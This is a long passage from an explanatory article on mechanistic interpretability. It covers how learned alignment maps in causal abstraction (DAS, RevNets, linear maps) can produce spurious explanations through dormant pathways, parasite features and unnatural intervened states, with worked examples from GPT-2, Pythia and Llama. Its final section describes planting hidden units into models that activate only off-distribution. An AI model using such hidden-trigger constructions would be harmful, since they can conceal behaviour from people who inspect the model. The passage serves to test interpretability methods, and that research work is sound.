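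These results do not illustrate the theorem directly, because it assumes a network that solves the task. A network that gets the answers wrong can still score 100% because the IIA counts only runs with a swap. In those runs, the map can move the network to a state that produces the right answer. Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel out, and the network gives its own wrong answer. The formal definition of abstraction also covers normal inputs, so the algorithm is not an abstraction of these networks, and measuring their ordinary accuracy would reveal this.

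An untrained model is therefore easy to rule out in practice, but the experiments matter because they show that the correct answers can come from training the map. The untrained network has no mechanism for the task, so that training must have supplied one. The same could happen when a map is trained on a competent network, and the network's ordinary accuracy would not reveal it.

Training does not always find such a map, though. When the researchers repeated the work on five other training runs of the 410-million-parameter model, they failed to align one trained model that could do the task. They attributed this to poor training of the map. In some runs the map did not improve for thousands of steps and then improved suddenly.

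### Simpler maps suffice as a network learns

The size of the map needed does change as the network learns. The 410-million-parameter model starts to get the task right at about training step 3,000. Sutter and colleagues trained maps of different depths on saved copies of the model from before and after that point:

- An eight-layer RevNet had a nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before any training.
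- A four-layer RevNet did almost as well but dipped at step 1,000. At that stage the model may mostly have been predicting common words and ignoring the context.
- RevNets with one or two layers reached a perfect IIA only later in training.
- A linear map came close to perfect only on the fully trained model, and its score rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy.

In small networks on the equality task, simpler maps also scored higher as training went on. A natural interpretation is that the map has to compute the variable itself if the network has no mechanism for it, and has less to compute once the network has learned to do so. If so, the IIA of a linear map is better evidence about the network than the IIA of an eight-layer RevNet. The researchers share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. They also point out that the linear map sometimes scored higher than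 the model's own accuracy, so it may have been learning some of the task as well.

### The dilemma

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that a network uses, like the positions that the "onion" networks store in the size of a vector. If they allow any map, every algorithm passes the test. They could choose something in between, but the theory of causal abstraction has no rule for how complex the map should be.

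In one of their own experiments, the linear IIA for And-Or-And in the last two layers rose and then fell as networks trained on the "and/or" task, while the RevNet's IIA stayed near perfect. Perhaps the networks first stored the variables linearly and later switched to a non-linear form that only the RevNet could find. Or perhaps they stopped using those variables. Either way, the linear score would be low and the RevNet's high, so the scores can't show which happened. The researchers lean towards the first explanation, but call it a hypothesis.

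Researchers had a similar argument about how powerful a probe should be, and never fully resolved it. Many turned to interventions partly because changing a network's behaviour seemed better evidence than reading a variable from it. The theorem shows that interventions have the same problem if they include a powerful learned component.

The simplest response is to allow only linear maps, which Sutter and colleagues think may be sensible if there is reason to think the network stores the variable linearly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) goes further and requires linear maps that never make a vector longer, so they can't magnify a tiny difference into a large one.

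Restricting the alignment map prevents it from acting as a lookup table, but the reason for choosing a particular restriction has to come from outside the test. If a researcher allows only linear maps, a high IIA doesn't show that networks store variables linearly, and a low one may only mean that the restriction was wrong. Sutter and colleagues prove in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also produce spurious alignments, and that even rotations can do so under stricter conditions.

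A researcher could instead allow any map but count its complexity against the explanation, much as description length does for probes. The prime-number map's 65 million entries would then count against the explanation that uses it. The Pythia results support this idea, since shallower maps were enough as the model learned the task.

It is hard to decide how heavily to penalize complexity, for example how much of a gain in IIA should justify one extra RevNet layer. The number of layers is also a rough measure that depends on the type of map. A polar-coordinate map that is simple to write down might take a RevNet several layers to imitate. A network may also use a variable that it stores in a complicated way, and the penalty would then count against the true explanation just as it does against a false one. Still, a plot of IIA against complexity is more informative than a single score because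 it shows how much the result depends on the choice of map.

**Learning and generalisation.** The theorem proves only that a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of swaps or that a learned map would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues acknowledged this and tested it. In their main language-model experiment, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. When they used different names for the test, even the flexible maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, non-linear maps still reached perfect IIA, and linear maps reached reasonably high IIA.

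This reply is the most useful because it distinguishes the trained model from the untrained one without limiting the map. An untrained network presumably gives each name an arbitrary vector, which a map can memorise but can't use to handle an unfamiliar name. The alignment that Boundless DAS found in an untrained network similarly failed its transfer tests.

But a false explanation can also pass a test on new inputs of the same kind as those used to fit the map. In the experiments on small networks, the objects were random vectors, so practically every test input was new to the map. The IIA was still over 80% on random networks and close to perfect for the wrong "and/or" algorithm. Those maps had learned something general about the whole range of inputs, such as how to tell whether two vectors are equal. The new-names experiment did not test whether a rival algorithm would also have passed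 on the trained model.

### Does a rock compute?

Philosophers faced much the same problem decades earlier, when they asked what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation. An early answer was that there must be a mapping from the object's physical states to the states of the computation. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this condition is far too easy to satisfy. A rock warming in the sun passes through a series of physical states. If we label the first "state A" of some program, the next "state B", and so on, the rock has gone through all the steps of the program. We could also label the same states as the steps of any other program, so if a mapping were enough, the rock would carry out every computation.

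The obvious objection is that the names describe only what the rock happened to do, whereas a computer would have done something different given different input. David Chalmers developed an objection of this kind in a 1996 paper that asked whether a rock implements every finite-state automaton, a simple type of abstract machine. He required the system to have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computation's state, with matching causal relations between them, and a rock would fail this test.

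In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues propose causal abstraction as a precise version of the causal requirement. On their account, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is an abstraction of the system after a translation from some permitted class. They recognise that the 2025 theorem is "an even stronger triviality argument" than those about rocks, because the match it describes holds under interventions as well as in the system's actual behaviour. If the permitted class includes every translation, every network that meets the theorem's assumptions implements every algorithm for its task.

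They give a small example that needs no infinite lookup table. It uses the equality task again, with a circuit that has two internal variables. D₁ records whether the first pair of objects matches, but nothing uses it. D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies D₂. This circuit never compares one equality with another. An invertible translation re-expresses its state as B₁ and B₂, where B₁ = D₁ and B₂ is true exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. B₂ always indicates whether the second pair matches.

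Suppose the base is (A, A, B, B), so that D₁, D₂, B₁ and B₂ are all true. Copying B₁ from a source whose first pair differs makes B₁ false and leaves B₂ true. Translating back makes D₁ false. It also makes D₂ false, because D₂ must differ from B₁'s old value to keep B₂ true. The circuit then outputs "false", exactly as the two-equality algorithm predicts, and it would pass every other swap of this kind. But the equalities were compared in the translation, when it computed the new value of D₂, rather than in the circuit.

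Geiger and colleagues are willing to say that the circuit implements the algorithm. The translation lets a researcher set B₁ and reliably get the effect the algorithm predicts, which is enough if causal explanation requires only this kind of control. They consider ruling out unnatural translations, or requiring an independent account of what the internal states represent, but either restriction would need further justification.

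Instead they separate implementation from explanation. A claim that a network implements an algorithm can be true and still explain very little. People usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do on untried inputs or after more training. For example, a child who solves the equality task with shapes and faces by comparing two equalities should also be able to solve it with arrows, once they can tell up from down. An algorithm is a good explanation if it supports predictions like this, which is more likely if its variables correspond to states the system relies on. As evidence, they cite 2025 work by Jing Huang and others, who used linear maps to find causal variables and could then predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task.

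This view makes the dilemma less severe, because no single class of maps has to be right for every network and purpose. A researcher can use a flexible map if the resulting explanation makes good predictions elsewhere. But "the network implements this algorithm" then becomes a much weaker claim than it sounds, and a high IIA from an unrestricted map provides almost no evidence about faithfulness.

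Predicting ordinary answers is not enough either. If a network correctly solves problems about both arrows and faces, every correct algorithm for the task predicts its answers equally well, including the algorithm used by the circuit with the idle variable. Evidence for one algorithm over another has to come from predictions on which they differ, such as which new inputs the network will get wrong, or how a swap learned on faces will affect a problem about arrows.

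## Linear maps that join unrelated directions

A linear map can combine two directions that the network never connects, even though it can't act as a lookup table. If the activations for two inputs differ along one direction, and the other direction can change the output, swapping along a mixture of the two may look just like swapping a real variable. Researchers described the first cases in 2023, the year DAS appeared.

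### A network with three neurons

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x, computes three hidden neurons and outputs a weighted sum of them:

h = (x, 0, x) and y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃.

The output always equals the input x, and only h₃ carries x to the output. The neuron h₁ also holds a copy of x, but it is disconnected because its outgoing weight is 0. The neuron h₂ is dormant. It is 0 on every input, but setting it to another value would change the output.

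With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying h₃ from the source to the base gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Copying h₁ gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. Copying h₂ changes nothing, since it is 0 in both states.

Now swap along v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), an equal mixture of h₁ and h₂:

1. The base has a value of 1/√2 along v and the source has 5/√2. The difference, 4/√2, comes entirely from h₁.
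2. The swap adds 4/√2 times v, which is (2, 2, 0), to the base. The new state is (3, 2, 1).
3. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

For any two numbers, a swap along v has exactly the same effect on the output as copying h₃, even though h₃ keeps its old value. The difference in h₁ determines how far the state moves. Half of that difference is added to h₂, and the outgoing weight of 2 makes up for the halving. No real input produces h₂ = 2, so the swap has activated a dormant pathway. A researcher who looked only at the outputs would conclude that the network stores its input along v.

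### The same effect in GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues then looked for dormant pathways in a real language model, GPT-2 Small, on a task called indirect object identification. Given "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". Kevin Wang and others had already found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to find the other name and copy it. The multi-layer perceptron in layer 8 is between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute almost nothing.

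Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction for name position inside that perceptron and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. Each test swap used two sentences that differed only in the order of "Mary" and "John" at the start, so a successful swap should make the model answer "John". A token's logit is the score the model gives it before converting scores into probabilities. Without a swap, the right name's logit is on average about 3.5 higher than the wrong name's, which makes the right name about 33 times as likely. The table shows the percentage of this gap that each swap removed. Above 100%, the wrong name's logit is higher on average.

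| What the swap copies | Drop in logit difference | Answers that change to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole perceptron layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the perceptron | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of that direction that affects the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part of that direction that the name-copying heads can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

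The learned direction in the perceptron removed nearly half of the gap, while copying the whole layer made the gap slightly wider. The reason is much the same as in the three-neuron network. The perceptron has 3,072 hidden neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its state have no effect on anything later. About half of the learned direction lay in these dimensions. That half distinguished the two word orders much better than the other half, and removing it eliminated most of the effect.

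The direction in the residual stream lost little of its effect when Makelov and colleagues removed the part that the name-copying heads can't read. It was also similar to the direction that most affects which name those heads attend to (cosine similarity 0.78, against about 0.03 for random directions). Only the heads already known to send the position signal wrote different values to the residual-stream direction for the two word orders. DAS can therefore find a direction that the network really uses, but it doesn't flag directions that the network doesn't use.

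The test sentences used new names, objects, places and wording, so overfitting doesn't explain the result in the perceptron. The result also wasn't due to a single direction being too small to hold the signal. A learned subspace of 100 dimensions removed 62% of the gap, but this fell to 17% when Makelov and colleagues copied the subspace's used and ignored parts separately, so that a difference in the ignored part could no longer affect the used part.

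In another check, Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on a copy of the perceptron with random weights and added the change caused by each swap to the real layer's output. DAS found a direction with a larger effect than the original direction. The dormant pathway therefore requires only a layer that receives the position signal from the residual stream and can write back to it, regardless of what the layer has learned. They expect to find such a pathway in most perceptrons that lie between two communicating parts of a network.

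### Is it an illusion?

Makelov et al. (2023) call these directions "interpretability illusions". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that hidden states naturally vary along dimensions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction will often lie partly in those dimensions too. Removing the ignored part could then weaken a faithful direction as well as a misleading one.

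They demonstrate this with h₃, the neuron that carries the input in the three-neuron network. The output depends only on the state's value along (0, 2, 1), so the part of h₃'s direction, (0, 0, 1), that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along that part alone moves the output from 1 to 1.8 rather than to 5, only 20% of the full effect, so the test classifies h₃'s direction as an illusion even though it is faithful.

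The 20% figure, however, assumes that the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) isn't rescaled. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length one before swapping. This removes the loss, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make the loss larger. The swapped state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5. The test can't identify the faithful direction in this network with or without rescaling. With rescaling, the used part of the misleading mixture v points the same way and also gives 5. Without it, v keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as h₃. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the used part can point in many directions instead of one.

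Makelov and colleagues point out a deeper problem with their small example. If we suitably rotate the axes of its hidden layer, v becomes the axis that carries the input to the output, and the other two axes are disconnected and dormant. The arithmetic gives no reason to prefer the original neurons. They answer that a similar redescription of GPT-2 would have to mix coordinates from the perceptron and the residual stream, and that the parts of a transformer do seem to have different jobs.

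They also consider whether the perceptron might hold two real position signals that normally cancel out, so that a swap would let one take effect. They think this is unlikely, partly because the pathway appears even with random weights, and partly because nearly every perceptron between the two groups of heads would need such a pair. But they admit that it is hard to define the true explanation of a network.

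A second dispute is whether DAS found anything at all. Wu and colleagues consider the 4.2% in the table a clear failure, since GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right and successful alignments usually score far higher. They also object to measuring success by the logit difference. A swap that lowers the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the logit difference without changing the answer.

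That warning about the measure is fair, but GPT-2 starts out favoring one answer at odds of 33 to 1, and removing 46.7% of the logit difference lowers them to about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually contribute to the answer in such a network, so a single component that shifts the odds this much is significant even if it can't change the answer alone.

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and got nearly the same scores, about 4% in the perceptron and 70% in the residual stream. Both groups agree that the perceptron carries little or no information about name position when the model runs normally. A researcher who required a high IIA would have rejected the perceptron direction without further tests.

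The reply's criticism of a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on GPT-2 XL to make "The Eiffel Tower is in" continue with "Rome", and again the effect vanished when they removed the ignored part. But they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. As Wu and colleagues point out, the high-level model here only returns the source's answer, which hardly explains how GPT-2 XL recalls facts.

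The experiment still matters for editing models. ROME, a popular editing method, changes a fact by making a small edit to one perceptron's output weights. Other researchers had found that it works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that in a range of middle layers the edit closely resembles a swap through a dormant pathway, which would explain why the fact doesn't have to be stored in the edited layer.

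The two papers are compatible on the main point, since a swap can have the predicted effect without showing how the network normally works, but a direction isn't necessarily unfaithful because it lies partly in dimensions the network ignores. Atticus Geiger, who co-invented DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper. That version, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), adds that the problem seems worst when DAS overfits a small dataset. Later work found spurious alignments even with large datasets and high scores, so the two together are not enough protection.

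### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues describe a more general version of the problem, in which neither direction has to be disconnected or dormant. They begin with a thought experiment about a language model that correctly writes "is" after "the key" and "are" after "the keys". Someone adds a neuron with no outgoing connections that is −1 if the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 if it is feminine, so the model behaves exactly as before. But a swap along a direction halfway between the new neuron and the direction that controls verb number would make the subject's gender change the verb.

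Real models don't need the extra neuron, because they already hold a lot of information that they don't use for the task at hand. The definitions are:

- A **discriminative direction** d separates two kinds of input. Hidden states of one kind have values above some threshold δ_d along d, and states of the other kind have values below −δ_d.
- A **steering direction** s controls the output. Moving a state's value along s above a threshold δ_s produces one behaviour, and moving it below −δ_s produces the other.

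A feature found with an alignment map is a parasite feature if the map uses differences along a direction d to move states along a direction s, even though d and s are causally independent in the network. In the addition task, d might separate sums with a carry from sums without one, while moving along s raises or lowers the answer by ten for a reason unrelated to the carry.

### How a linear map joins the two directions

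When DAS swaps a single coordinate with a rotation, it reads and writes along the same direction v. It measures how much the source and base differ along v, then moves the base by that amount along v. Other invertible linear maps can read along one direction, r, and write along another, w:

h* = h_b + (r·h_s − r·h_b)w.

The direction r comes from the map and w comes from its inverse, and the only constraint on the pair is r·w = 1. If d and s are at right angles, the map can use r = d and w = d + ks for any number k. The swap then measures the difference between source and base along d, and moves the base k times that far along s.

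For this to pass as a real variable, k has to meet two requirements. The first is that a swap between a base and source of the same kind should leave the output the same. Let *spread* be the largest difference along d between two states of the same kind, and *gap* the shortest distance from any ordinary state to a steering threshold. The swap meets this requirement if k × spread < gap.

If the base and source are of different kinds, the swap should change the output even for the state that has furthest to go. Let *max* be the largest distance from zero of any ordinary state along s. States of different kinds differ by more than 2δ_d along d, so the swap moves far enough if 2kδ_d > max + δ_s. Some value of k meets both requirements if

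gap / spread > (max + δ_s) / 2δ_d.

This is the separation condition in Sutter and colleagues' theorem. If it holds, some invertible linear map makes swaps of the parasite feature work for every pair of inputs. The full proof also covers directions that aren't at right angles, as long as they don't lie along the same line.

For example, suppose sums with a carry have values between 3.2 and 4 along d, and sums without one have values between −4 and −3.2. Along s, all ordinary states lie between −1 and 1, and the steering thresholds are at 3 and −3. Then the spread is 0.8, the gap is 2 and max is 1. With δ_d = 3, the condition holds because 2 / 0.8 = 2.5 is greater than 4 / 6 ≈ 0.67, and any k between them works. With k = 1, a swap between different kinds moves the state at least 6.4 along s, and a swap within a kind moves it at most 0.8.

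The condition is only about distances. It doesn't require the network to have any connection between d and s.

A rotation is more restricted than a general linear map. When d and s are at right angles, it can turn at most half of a difference along d into movement along s, as in the three-neuron network. In the example, the difference is 6.4, so a rotation can move a state by at most 3.2, but a state at −1 has to move 4 to reach the upper threshold. Sutter and colleagues' theorem for rotations therefore has stricter conditions. The two kinds of state have to be far enough apart that δ_d > max + δ_s, and states of the same kind have to stay close together along both directions.

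### Gender made to control verb number

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Each map rotates the whole hidden state, then applies a 2 × 2 matrix to the first two rotated coordinates. The swap replaces the first of the two resulting coordinates. For comparison, they also trained ordinary rotations and swapped one rotated coordinate.

The first experiment carried out the thought experiment in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. In the deliberately absurd high-level model, a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one, so "The woman next to the counter" should continue with "are". The researchers trained the maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 new pairs, measuring how far a swap shifts the odds from one verb form to the other.

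The more flexible maps had strong effects across Pythia's layers. Rotations had weaker and less consistent effects. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best rotation multiplied the odds of the target verb by about 8, and the best of the more flexible maps by about 17. In GPT-2 Medium, the best rotation and the best flexible map both multiplied the odds by about 12. So restricting the maps to rotations doesn't reliably prevent this kind of false positive, even if it makes it less likely in some models.

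This explanation is easy to rule out because the models don't produce "are" after "the woman" in ordinary use. Checking outputs without a swap is enough to show this, as with the untrained language models in the previous section. A parasite feature is more likely to mislead researchers when the high-level model gives the right answers.

### The carry in Llama 3.1 8B

The carry explanation of addition gives the right answers. A benchmark of interpretability methods included the carry as a plausible variable, but rotations failed to align it with Llama 3.1 8B. That left open whether the model had no carry or stored it in a form that rotations couldn't capture.

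Sutter and colleagues trained their maps on 34,400 pairs of sums and tested them on 1,000 more. Rotations again did not align the carry consistently, but the more flexible maps did, with high accuracy. A researcher could easily have concluded that the model does carry digits and that the earlier searches were too restrictive.

But the same kind of map could also give the carry other values. At layer 20, where the alignment worked best, Sutter and colleagues trained new maps to change the answer by some other number n instead of 10. With n = 7, removing the carry from 27 + 64 should give 84, which doesn't correspond to any sensible method of addition. For every n from 1 to 10, at least 96.6% of swaps gave the predicted answer. This is like a control task for the alignment map. Since a carry worth 7 passes the test about as easily as a carry worth 10, passing is very weak evidence that the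 model uses the school method.

A third task gave a similar result with words. Llama read sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and judged whether the sentiment was positive or negative. Training produced a map that controlled the judgement through the type of noun, entertainment or food, instead of the adjectives. On sentences with new words, swapping the noun type multiplied the odds of the target judgement by about 37. The match was less clean than in the earlier tasks, because swaps between nouns of the same type also shifted the odds.

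These results weaken two safeguards from the earlier debate. Makelov and colleagues had recommended searching in the residual stream, where they expected fewer illusions, but both the gender and the carry maps acted there. Wu and colleagues had found that an alignment in GPT-2's perceptron did not score well on new inputs, but the carry alignment did score well on new sums.

### Mapping what each position does

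A high score doesn't show whether a linear map has found a parasite feature, so Sutter and colleagues examined the two coordinates that the 2 × 2 matrix acts on. They moved the state of a randomly chosen prompt to points across the plane formed by these coordinates and recorded how the output changed at each one. They call the resulting plot, which also marks where unedited prompts lie, a landscape.

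In the carry landscape at layer 20, sums with and without a carry form two clusters along one diagonal, both in a region where the answer doesn't change. The regions that raise or lower the answer by ten lie further out, along the other diagonal. So the position that identifies a sum as having a carry doesn't add ten to the answer. The gender landscape in Pythia has the same pattern.

For comparison, they trained the same kind of map on a variable that language models do use for subject–verb agreement, whether the subject is singular or plural. Each prompt already lies in the region that produces the verb form matching its subject, so a single direction can both separate the inputs and steer the output.

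The contrast makes sense, because if a network reads a variable from some position, its ordinary inputs should already be at the positions that produce their ordinary outputs. But Sutter and colleagues show only one faithful landscape, and it comes from grammar rather than arithmetic. We don't yet know how often the method would misclassify a faithful feature as a parasite, or the reverse.

They also deleted the two-dimensional carry subspace at layer 20, which lowered Llama's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random two-dimensional subspaces left accuracy at 99.12% on average over ten trials, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points. The learned subspace may therefore matter slightly more than a random one, but deleting it should have caused many more errors if the model relied on it for the carry.

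Other parts of the network may compensate for the deletion, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, so the small drop isn't proof on its own. The drop, the landscape, and the maps that made the carry worth other amounts are together good evidence that this alignment is spurious. Llama could still compute a carry, either by storing it non-linearly or by using it in an earlier layer and leaving only a trace by layer 20.

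### When are two directions independent?

The definition of a parasite feature requires d and s to be causally independent, and Sutter and colleagues admit that they use this term informally. They offer two conditions that they think are usually enough to establish it:

- **The concepts are unrelated in the training data.** A subject's gender has no bearing on whether an English verb is singular or plural, so a competent model should handle them separately.
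- **The directions don't interact in the network.** Moving a state along d doesn't change where the steering thresholds lie along s.

The first condition is enough to decide the gender case but not the carry case, because a carry adds ten to the answer. Calling the carry alignment parasitic therefore depends on evidence about the network itself, such as the landscape and the deletion. Two directions might also fail one of these conditions and still be independent, because a network could process two related concepts separately or have a mechanism that cancels an interaction between them.

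Checking for a right angle can't settle whether two directions are unrelated either. Later layers can combine two perpendicular directions, as the network for "p and q" did with its two inputs. Conversely, parasite features can use directions that aren't perpendicular. Sutter and colleagues treat a right angle as one sign that two directions are unrelated, not as part of the definition.

The steering direction can also be one that the network uses all the time, such as the direction for verb number. The test that revealed GPT-2's dormant pathway would then show little wrong, since later layers respond to both directions. The swapped state may even lie among the states that the network naturally produces on other inputs.

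Wu and colleagues' defence of directions that the network ignores is harder to apply to these cases. A faithful direction may well lie partly in ignored dimensions, but that doesn't make a link between gender and verb number part of the network's computation. Sutter and colleagues argue that the link is unfaithful because the map supplies it, and that almost any pair of directions with the right spacing would pass the test just as well. But to apply that argument to a plausible variable, a researcher first has to find out whether the network connects the two directions, which the swap was supposed to show.

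## Interventions that push a network into unnatural states

Copying part of one hidden state into another may create a state that no input produces, as in the three-neuron network. The layers after the swap then process a state they never normally receive, so the predicted answer may provide no evidence of how the network usually works.

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call the gap between edited and natural states "divergence". They examine how common it is and when it undermines an explanation.

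### How swaps leave the natural range

Suppose the hidden states for one kind of input fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the disc, on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is √2 ≈ 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that among convex shapes (those without dents or holes), only a box with its sides along the axes contains every state made this way. The same applies to DAS, with the learned axes in place of the original ones.

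Strictly speaking, nearly every edit produces an unnatural state. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that adding the average activation difference between two sets of prompts almost surely gives a hidden state that no prompt can produce exactly. Prompts are countable, so natural states fill almost none of the space, and even a tiny change will usually miss them. The important questions are therefore how far an edited state is from the natural ones and whether later layers respond to the difference.

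Grant and colleagues measured the distance between natural and altered states for three methods on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: adding an average difference, rebuilding states with a sparse autoencoder (a network that re-expresses a state as a few active features), and swapping with Boundless DAS. They used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the points in one cloud have to move, on average, to form the other. For all three methods, the distance was larger than the baseline distance between natural states. The researchers add that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

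Unnatural states can visibly change a network's behaviour. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The average hidden states for the seven answers lie around a loop. When the researchers moved the hidden state along the loop from one day to another, the model's probability shifted smoothly through the days in between. It jumped between days that aren't neighbours when they moved the state in a straight line across the middle instead.

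A partial swap can mislead even without a dormant pathway, because the effect of the copied part depends on what the rest of the network is doing. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-2 Small's attention heads by the effect of putting a corrupted value into a normal run, then by the effect of putting a normal value into a corrupted run. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. For name prompts that differed more, the correlation was 0.51, and it fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium. So it helps to choose a base and source that are as similar as the test allows.

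### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call divergence harmless if it doesn't affect later computation. If the next layer multiplies the state h by a matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 has no effect, because W(h + v) = Wh. Similarly, if the network uses only the sign of a coordinate, replacing a 3 with a 0.5 might create a combination of values that never occurs naturally, but the output would stay the same.

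Divergence is pernicious if it activates a dormant pathway (in their terms, a hidden pathway) or prepares a change that appears only in some other context. Their example has a hidden state of four numbers and a next layer of three units:

- u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The network outputs "A" if the three units add up to more than 0. Inputs of class A produce the states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), with totals of 0.25 and 0.5. Inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), with totals of 0. u₃ is 0 for all four states.

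The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the two class B states changes both answers to "A":

| Original state | Edited state | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the first row, the answer depends entirely on u₃, which no natural input activates. Grant and colleagues suggest checking for this by moving the edited state to the nearest mixture of real class A states. That mixture, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), gives a total of 0, so the effect disappears. But the second edited state has the same nearest mixture, so the check also rejects the edit that worked through u₁, a unit that real class A inputs activate.

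In an extension of the example, a third answer, "C", competes with "A", and its score rises with a context value. On natural inputs "C" never wins while that value is below 1, but after the first edit it wins once the value exceeds 0.75. A researcher who tested the edit only at lower values would see nothing wrong. Nobody can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing the intervention in several and reporting any divergence that later layers don't ignore. Some researchers have begun to report divergence. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026) reports that edits to merged language models moved hidden states by 1.5% to 14% of their length, which was at most 0.6 times the normal spread between prompts.

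Whether a given divergence does harm depends on the researcher's claim. Control that runs through a dormant pathway may not matter if the claim is only that a subspace can control the output, but it is a serious problem if the claim is that the network normally uses that subspace.

### A penalty for unnatural states

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS training, which they call the counterfactual latent loss. It pulls each swapped state h* towards a target h_CL, the average of natural states that have the variable values the swapped state is supposed to have:

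L = L_DAS + ε × [½‖h* − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(h*, h_CL)].

L_DAS is the ordinary loss, ε sets the strength of the penalty, and cos is the cosine similarity.

For example, suppose the high-level model says that a layer holds the tens sum, the carry and the last digit of the answer. Changing the carry to 0 in 27 + 64 should then produce a state with a tens sum of 8, no carry and a last digit of 1. Real sums such as 20 + 61 have those values, so their average state can serve as the target. But if the layer also holds the full ones sum, 11, no real sum can provide a target, because a ones sum of 11 always produces a carry.

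In the Boundless DAS experiment on Alpaca, small values of ε reduced divergence without lowering the IIA. Grant and colleagues also trained a small classifier on artificial data and fitted alignments using only a version of the penalty restricted to the causal directions. Divergence along those directions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and the IIA was above 99% in both cases. These alignments also transferred better to classes that were not used to fit them.

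The penalty reduces harmless divergence as well as pernicious divergence, and Grant and colleagues say it doesn't rule out dormant pathways. The penalty also takes its targets from the high-level model under test, so if that model is wrong, states are pulled towards natural ones that may not be the right counterparts. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model on hidden states, without using a high-level model. The diffusion model can move edited states back towards natural ones.

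### Planting pathways in language models

It is hard to evaluate any of these safeguards on a real network, because nobody knows which successful interventions used a dormant pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by adding the pathways themselves. They worked with GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, and proceeded as follows:

1. Collect prompts that the model answers correctly. One task was verb agreement ("The keys near the cabinet" should continue with "are"), and the other was gender ("The king from Paris said that" should continue with "he").
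2. Choose a direction u in the input x to a later perceptron, and find the highest value along u on any of the prompts.
3. Add a unit that computes a = ReLU(u·x − b), with b slightly above that highest value. If the highest value is 2.0 and b is 2.2, the unit gives 0 on every prompt. If an intervention pushes the value to 2.7, it gives 0.5.
4. Connect the unit to the answer. Going one standard deviation past the threshold shifts the logit difference between the two answers by about 3, which multiplies the odds by about 20.
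5. Intervene on an earlier hidden state, and count a success if the model gives the source's answer.
6. Repeat the intervention with the planted units switched off. If the answer flips, the success depended on them.

Each model had 24 planted units at a time, in one of four designs. In the simplest, the units were new and wrote directly to the answer. In the second, they drove an existing neuron, and in the third, they drove 64 existing neurons. The fourth design spread the signal over 128 neurons and kept each within its natural range, so only the combination was unnatural.

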